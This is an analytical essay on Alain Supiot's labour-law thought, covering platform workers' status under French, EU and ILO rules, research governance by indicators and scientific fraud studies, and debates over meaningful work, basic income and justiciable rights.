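In 2017 Supiot proposed an alternative, published in English as *A Labour Code for the 21st Century*. The Green European Journal describes it as a reform to protect workers while giving them autonomy in how work is organised and designed. The proposal appears to favour economic dependence over subordination as the test of employment, and to give more protection to more dependent workers. This would continue the 1999 report's plan for a common labour law.

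French courts do not apply that test. In a case about an Uber driver, a Lyon court held that economic dependence alone does not create an employment contract, according to Eurofound's *French Cour de Cassation*. The Cour de cassation annulled that judgment in January 2023, but on the ground that the facts did amount to subordination.

The great advantage of a dependence test is that a platform could not escape it by removing instructions from its app. But it would work less well for people who use several apps. Suppose two drivers each earn €2,000 a month, one making €1,800 of it through Uber and the other making €800, €700 and €500 through three companies. If the threshold is half a worker's income from one client, as in the German rule that the 1999 experts described, only the first driver is protected, although both do the same work under the same kind of ratings. To protect both, the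 law would have to measure dependence on platforms as a group and then divide the cost of protection among them.

An intermediate status, like that of "workers" in British law, gives platform drivers some rights without classifying them as employees. Uber's British drivers won a minimum wage and paid holiday this way, but not protection against unfair dismissal, which matters a good deal to people whose accounts can be deactivated by software. An intermediate status also creates a second legal boundary to dispute, since workers must be distinguished from both employees and the self-employed.

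A presumption of employment moves the burden of proof from the worker to the company without changing the definition of an employee. The Take Eat Easy courier had to prove that he was an employee, whereas under a presumption the company would have had to prove that he was not. This helps workers most when the company holds the evidence, such as the settings of its software, and less when the company can point to the freedoms that convinced the court in July 2025.

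### The European directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of October 2024 presumes that people are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. However, national law defines control, which is why Ranc doubts that the presumption will apply to Uber in France. The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers is wrongly classified as self-employed, so even perfect enforcement would not change the status of the other four.

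The rules on algorithms also apply to the self-employed. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems evaluate them, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss them. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) also mentions a right to contest decisions that affect working conditions. Platforms may not process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state.

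Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Unions warn that some other countries plan to use the occasion to weaken existing labour law, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). France is still drafting its law. Until it passes, a French driver cannot invoke the directive's presumption of employment against Uber, because directives bind states, not private companies.

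Germany has not published a draft, and a presumption might do little for many food couriers there, because a subcontractor may already employ them. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes a delivery business built on such subcontractors. The 1999 experts found the same problem in client firms that shaped the work of people they did not employ. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ couriers directly.

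### The ILO Convention

Supiot also contributed to the international rules through the ILO's Global Commission on the Future of Work, which in 2019 called for an international system to guarantee platform workers minimum rights. Leclerc (2020) explains in *La technologie au service du travail décent* that the commission took the 2006 convention on seafarers as its model because that convention also deals with employers and workers under different jurisdictions.

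Negotiations in 2025 produced little beyond definitions and scope, according to Vogt, a lawyer at the Solidarity Center, a workers' rights organisation. On 12 June 2026 the ILO's annual conference adopted Convention No. 193 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The convention takes effect a year after two states have ratified it, so it cannot be in force before June 2027. It will bind only states that ratify it.

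The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers platform workers whether or not they are employees. They may leave a dangerous situation without undue consequences and ask for a written explanation of important automated decisions. States must classify workers mainly by the facts, but the Convention contains no presumption of employment. It guarantees the minimum wage only to employees, and States need only "give consideration" to extending it to other platform workers.

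De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, reads the clause on classification as allowing national presumptions. He assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, but the wording supports his reading, since it allows states to consider elements beyond the facts it lists.

| What Supiot asks for | EU directive | ILO Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Facts count for more than the contract's label | Yes, and the platform must disprove employment | Yes, without a presumption |
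| Protection for dependent workers who are not employees | Mainly against automated decisions | Safety, explanations and social security on a par with other self-employed people, but no minimum pay |
| Control over the design of algorithms | Risk assessment and consultation | Information and "responsible use" |
| A say in what the work is for | No | No |
| Rights that follow a person between jobs | No | No |

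Neither text limits the targets themselves, which matter most to Supiot's theory of programming. De Stefano (2025) drafted a convention for the negotiations, at the request of the International Trade Union Confederation, that at least defined them. Its term "quota" covered any speed or number of tasks that an algorithm assigns or even recommends, if the platform may act against workers who miss it. The Convention that the ILO adopted does not contain the word.

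## What Supiot means by really human work

For Supiot, an employment contract for every delivery rider would not be enough, because the riders would have no more say than before in what the work is for or how the company organises it. He discussed this problem in his closing lecture at the Collège de France on 22 May 2019, published in English as *Labour is not a commodity* (2021) and in Italian as *Il lavoro non è una merce* (2022).

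### Labour as a commodity

Supiot traces the employment contract to the hire of services, a contract from Roman law in which a person rents out his own work. After France abolished its guilds in 1791, this form spread to both skilled and unskilled work. The parties exchange an amount of time for an amount of money. This treats labour as a commodity that can be separated from the person selling it, although workers have to be present for all the hours they sell.

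The idea that labour is a fictitious commodity comes from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who thought the same of land and money. Supiot doesn't object to legal fictions as such, but he argues that this one was bearable only because labour law wrote a status into the contract, with rules on matters such as hours, illness and old age that serve longer-term needs than the market does. He complains that people now mistake the fiction for fact.

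This exchange leaves out the purpose of the work. A machine operator in a printing works earns the same €14 an hour whether she prints school atlases or casino flyers. Her employer owns what she prints, and her contract gives her no say in what it is. The products are a means of making money for the company too, because the French civil code defines a company by the profits its members hope to share. Supiot compares the bottom line of the employer's accounts to that of the employee's payslip.

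Supiot knows that this describes the contract better than it describes many workers. He recalls Kafka's story about the Great Wall of China, in which the builders work on short, separate sections because the skilled men would despair if they never saw anything finished. On the day of his lecture, France enacted a law that lets a company write a purpose beyond profit into its statutes, an attempt he found timid.

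### Work that the law organises around the task

French law already exempts two groups from the commodity model, at least on paper. A doctor or lawyer in private practice charges a fee, but the standards of her profession bind her even when a client would pay her to ignore them. The state sets a civil servant's pay so that he can live with dignity, whatever the labour market would offer him. His superiors give him orders but serve the same public as he does. In both cases the nature of the task decides the worker's legal position. Supiot calls this an "ergological" conception of work, from the Greek word for work, and thinks a new status for everybody might develop from these old ones.

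The regulated professions and the civil service show that law can organise work around its object, but their results are less reassuring. The head of the hospital ward who has to reduce the average length of stay may well belong to both a regulated profession and the French civil service, yet she was still given the five-day target. Such a status gives her some basis for resisting a target, but it does not stop a ministry from setting one. Professions have also used their standards to keep competitors out and fees up.

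### The ILO texts and the three conditions

Supiot takes the phrase "really human work" from a difference between the French and English versions of the ILO's 1919 Constitution. According to the preamble, a nation with bad labour standards holds back the others. In the French text, *Constitution de l'OIT* (2021), such a nation has failed to adopt "un régime de travail réellement humain", a really human labour regime. The English text refers only to "humane conditions of labour".

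In his 2018 chapter *De la juste division du travail*, Supiot explains that a regime is a system of rules that holds a community together, as a pension scheme does. He reads the French text as covering the work itself, so it rules out inhuman work even under humane conditions. A safe, well-paid job with short hours would still be ruled out if the worker were treated as a machine.

He concedes that the preamble's list of examples supports the English version, since it covers matters such as wages, hours, safety and union freedom. Perulli (2018), also a labour lawyer, likewise describes the ILO's original mandate as limited to improving working conditions. The French wording permits Supiot's reading but is weak support for such a large ambition.

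The Declaration of Philadelphia, which the ILO adopted in May 1944 and annexed to its Constitution, is a much better source. It commits the organisation to promoting jobs in which workers have "the satisfaction of giving the fullest measure of their skill" and contribute most to the common well-being. The English and French texts agree here. Supiot sometimes calls this a right of workers, but the Declaration presents it as an aim for national programmes, and no individual could enforce it in court.

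From the Declaration he derives three conditions for a really human labour regime:

1. It gives workers physical and economic security.
2. It lets them use their intelligence, which requires freedom in the work as well as freedom to choose a job.
3. It serves the common good, with a social and ecological responsibility that grows with each worker's freedom and security.

The post-war exchange of obedience for security met only the first condition. The last condition makes responsibility proportionate, which keeps it from falling on people who can do nothing about the problem. A chemical engineer with a permanent post who keeps quiet about a leak would be more to blame than the temporary worker who cleans the tanks.

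### University research run by indicators

Supiot applies the idea to his own profession. Medieval friars who taught without pay held that knowledge is a gift of God that nobody may sell. Church lawyers replied that a master could charge for the labour of teaching, but not for the knowledge. Modern universities took a similar approach by giving established researchers secure posts and wide freedom, as civil servants in France and through tenure in the United States. In return, Supiot says, these researchers owe the public independence and impartiality.

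He thinks governance by numbers is undoing this arrangement. Universities count publications, patents and grants, which lets them assess work without reading it. One popular measure, the h-index, is 10 for a researcher who has ten papers with at least ten citations each. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem in mathematics, in three papers that he posted online but never sent to a journal. Three papers can't give anyone an h-index above three, however many citations they receive. Supiot remarks that Perelman is a researcher of little value by such measures.

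France also merged research institutions to climb the Shanghai ranking of universities. The ranking rewards size, so two universities that publish 5,000 papers each will rise if they merge, even without any new discoveries. Supiot suggests merging them all into a single "Université de France" to take first place at once. Researchers also adapt, by pretending to answer the questions in their grant contracts while they work on the ones that interest them. Supiot expects researchers to conform and to dress up their results in ways that can verge on fraud.

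The lecture cites Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012), *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications*, on fraud. They took all 2,047 articles that PubMed, an index of biomedical research, listed as retracted as of 3 May 2012, and tried to establish why each was retracted. Because retraction notices are often evasive, they also consulted official investigations, news reports and the website Retraction Watch, which led them to change the apparent cause in 158 cases. Misconduct accounted for 67.4% of the retractions and honest error for 21.3%. The misconduct consisted of fraud or suspected fraud (43.4% of all retractions), duplicate publication (14.2%) and plagiarism (9.8%).

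These figures do not show that indicators cause fraud. The study has no comparison group of sound papers and no information on how universities assessed the researchers. About one in 12,000 papers in the index had been retracted, and 38 research groups produced almost 44% of the retractions for fraud. Casadevall said, in Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *Misconduct, not error, accounts for most scientific paper retractions*, that he and his colleagues were not looking at "a systemic disease". The share of articles retracted for fraud had grown nearly tenfold since 1975, partly because of better detection. Fang and colleagues suspected that science's winner-takes-all rewards encourage cheating, but they did not test this.

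Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015), in *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage, Not Gender or Pressures to Publish*, compared 611 retracted papers with 1,181 others from the same journals. Productive and highly cited researchers were less likely to have had a paper retracted, the opposite of what one would expect if pressure to publish drove misconduct. But the risk appeared higher in countries that pay researchers cash for publications.

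Fanelli, Schleicher and colleagues, including Fang and Casadevall, looked more closely at that exception in *Do individual and institutional predictors of misconduct vary by country?* (2022). They matched 293 papers containing suspiciously duplicated images with 586 clean ones from the same countries. Where researchers earned cash for papers, above all in China, the more productive ones had a higher risk of image duplication. Some Chinese institutions paid up to $165,000 for an article in *Nature* or *Science*. In other countries, including Britain and the United States, the pattern was absent or reversed.

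So tying money directly to a number probably does tempt some people to cheat, as Supiot's theory would predict, but the evidence does not show that indicators in general have this effect. It does not show that they are harmless either. Productive researchers may be the ones who feel the least pressure, and none of these studies measured conformism, which could do more damage than fraud without leading to retractions.

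### Justice in the division of labour

Supiot first gave *La justice au travail* ("Justice at work") as the opening lecture of the 2021 Rendez-Vous de l'Histoire, a French history festival, and published it as a book in 2022. In Verso's *A society that holds out to its young people the ideal of becoming millionaires*, an interview about the book, he explains that the title refers both to the just distribution of work and its fruits and to the demand for justice as a force in history. He argues that people begin with an experience of injustice, such as the misery of nineteenth-century factory workers, and look for its causes, rather than starting with a picture of a just order and applying it.

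This puts Supiot at odds with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who called social justice a mirage because nobody decides what a market pays each person. In the 2019 lecture, Supiot said the mirage was the market's spontaneous order. In his view, a labour market exists only because law supplies the contract and the status that make it liveable, and where law is withdrawn, the strong take over. This doesn't quite refute Hayek, who also thought that markets need law and accepted a minimum income outside them. Hayek rejected law that aims at a particular distribution. To counter that view, Supiot has to rely on his historical claim that too much injustice ends in violence. The two world wars and the anger of recent years give this claim some support, though both had other causes.

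Supiot's 2018 chapter goes back to Athens in the sixth century BC, when debt threatened the city with civil war. The lawgiver Solon cancelled the debts, banned enslavement for debt, encouraged crafts and admitted people who lived by their work to the assembly. Supiot concludes that justice concerns what people do as well as what they have and who they are. He complains that politics has moved from wealth to identity. He notes that France lengthened its list of banned grounds for discrimination 15 times between 1995 and 2017 while jobs became less secure, and says this was no accident. But the two trends could easily have separate causes, and a woman whom an employer rejects because of her skin colour loses wages as well as recognition.

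A just division of labour has to settle who does each task and what each task contains. In Supiot's example of a large restaurant, someone writes the menus and someone cleans the toilets. Plato would have assigned people to tasks according to their nature. Gandhi wanted to keep hereditary occupations but give them equal worth, which Supiot considers too hopeful because organised work always involves some hierarchy. Supiot's own three conditions help more with the content of a job than with who must do it. Cleaning can be secure and is plainly useful, but it leaves less room for invention than writing menus, and somebody still has to do it. At the end of the 2019 lecture, Supiot recalls Kafka's singing mouse Josephine, who wants her art to excuse her from ordinary work. He sympathises with her but sides with the mice who refuse her request.

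### The debt of life

In *Labour law and debt of life*, his award speech of June 2025, Supiot extends responsibility at work to people not yet born. He argues that everyone is born into a chain of generations before agreeing to anything, whereas Western political thought since Hobbes has imagined society as a contract between individuals. Under what he calls the debt of life, we owe our parents care, and we owe our descendants life, an education and an Earth at least as liveable as the one we inherited.

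Supiot's example from existing law is the pay-as-you-go pension, in which workers pay for retirees' pensions and count on the next generation to do the same for them. Funded pensions instead invest each person's savings. He objects that they set generations against each other, because a pension fund gains when the companies it invests in give more to shareholders and less to employees.

He also thinks that speaking of a debt to future generations, rather than of their rights, avoids the puzzle of how people who do not exist can hold rights. It does, because the debtors are alive now. But unborn creditors cannot sue either, so someone living still has to bring the claim.

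Supiot would give workers part of that role. He wants collective bargaining and the right to strike to cover the content and meaning of work, and he wants workers to be free, alone or together, to refuse tasks likely to harm the human mind or the environment. The staff of the hospital ward could then strike over the five-day target as well as their pay. However, the international employers' organisation has disputed since 2012 that international law recognises a right to strike.

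### Income, choice and the content of work

Many people who share Supiot's concern about insecurity would not try to change the content of work. The World Bank's 2019 report on the changing nature of work, for example, recommended investing in education and health and guaranteeing a social minimum that would not depend on a formal job. Its position on security is closer to Supiot's than his tone suggests, because he also argued in his 1999 report that protection should extend beyond employment.

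Supiot cites the Bank's report only as an example of thinking in terms of "human capital", an idea he credits to Stalin and considers strictly accurate only in slave owners' accounts. This is one of his weaker arguments. Adam Smith counted people's acquired abilities as part of a nation's capital in 1776, and economists who use the term are measuring skills and health, not treating people as property. Supiot's own 2009 remark that there is no wealth other than human beings is fairly close to the Stalin sentence he quotes. He does have a point about what the concept omits. Economists can use it to value a nurse's training by the wages it brings her, but it doesn't cover whether she can use that training on the ward.

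Defenders of a basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone, claim that it offers freedom as well as security. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argues that people with such an income can turn down bad jobs and afford to take badly paid work they find worthwhile. Employers would have to improve dull work or pay more for it, and no official would need to decide which work has meaning.

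Supiot replies that an income cannot replace what young people learn from working. This is a strong objection to paying people an income in place of jobs that have disappeared. It is much weaker against Van Parijs, whose scheme does not stop anyone from working. In 2017 and 2018 Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month without conditions, and they did not withdraw from work, but a two-year trial cannot show how people would behave if they expected the money for life. A better argument for Supiot's position is that being able to leave a job does little to change it when every employer in the trade uses the same software and targets.

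Liberals object instead that people disagree about what makes work worthwhile, and that the state should not take sides. The American philosopher Richard Arneson argued in 1987 against a right to meaningful work, partly because some people would rather have more money or free time. A painter may choose a dull night shift as a security guard because it pays for her days in the studio. If a law meant to make work more human required her shift to be fulfilling, and her wages fell as a result, it would make her life worse.

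Supiot's demand for bargaining partly answers this objection, because it leaves the judgment with the people doing the work. But it creates a problem for his third condition. Suppose a pesticide plant employs 400 people, and 300 of them vote to keep making a product that poisons the local river. The workers have had a say, but the pollution continues. If a judge overrules them, the state is once again deciding which work is worth doing. The liberal objection is weaker here, though, because a rule against poisoning rivers protects other people and needs no theory of fulfilment, so the law can be stricter about the harm work does than about whether it is meaningful.

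### What a court could enforce

Machado and Zanoni (2020), reviewing the lecture for a Brazilian journal, credit Supiot's courses with building a framework for interpreting the present crisis of work. To serve as a legal standard, that framework would also have to settle what a judge should order. Courts can enforce security fairly easily by checking wages or counting hours. They cannot measure intelligence or usefulness that way, and a judge who tried would probably create another indicator.

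Supiot comes closest to an answer on freedom with the employer's safety duty, the basis for the ruling on "management by fear". Judges can recognise a way of managing that makes people ill without defining fulfilling work. He reports that cases of psychiatric illness at work in France rose sevenfold between 2012 and 2017, although so steep a rise may partly reflect greater willingness to recognise such cases. The duty sets only a minimum, because a job can be healthy and still leave no room for thought.

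The Auroux reforms of 1982 gave French employees a right to express themselves collectively on the content and organisation of their work. A court can require an employer to hold meetings for this purpose but cannot make the employer act on what employees say. This is why Supiot's proposal to let employees also bargain and strike over these subjects matters.

Supiot links the usefulness and ecological responsibility of work to the right to raise the alarm. The Auroux reforms recognised this right for dangerous situations at work, and in April 2019 the European Parliament approved a directive protecting people who report breaches of EU law. The right to refuse harmful tasks, which he later called for, could work in much the same way. French employees may already withdraw from a task if they have reasonable grounds to think it seriously and imminently endangers their life or health. Judges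 decide whether the grounds were reasonable, and they could apply the same test to a task that endangers a river.

Journalists offer a precedent closer to the meaning of work. Since 1935 a French journalist has been able to leave with severance pay if her newspaper changes its character or orientation so much that staying would damage her honour or reputation. The court compares what she agreed to work for with what the owner has made of it, without judging the paper's quality. Other occupations could have a similar clause, at least where the employer has stated a purpose that a judge can measure the change against. Such rules would let people leave jobs they can't defend, but would not oblige anyone to offer them better ones.
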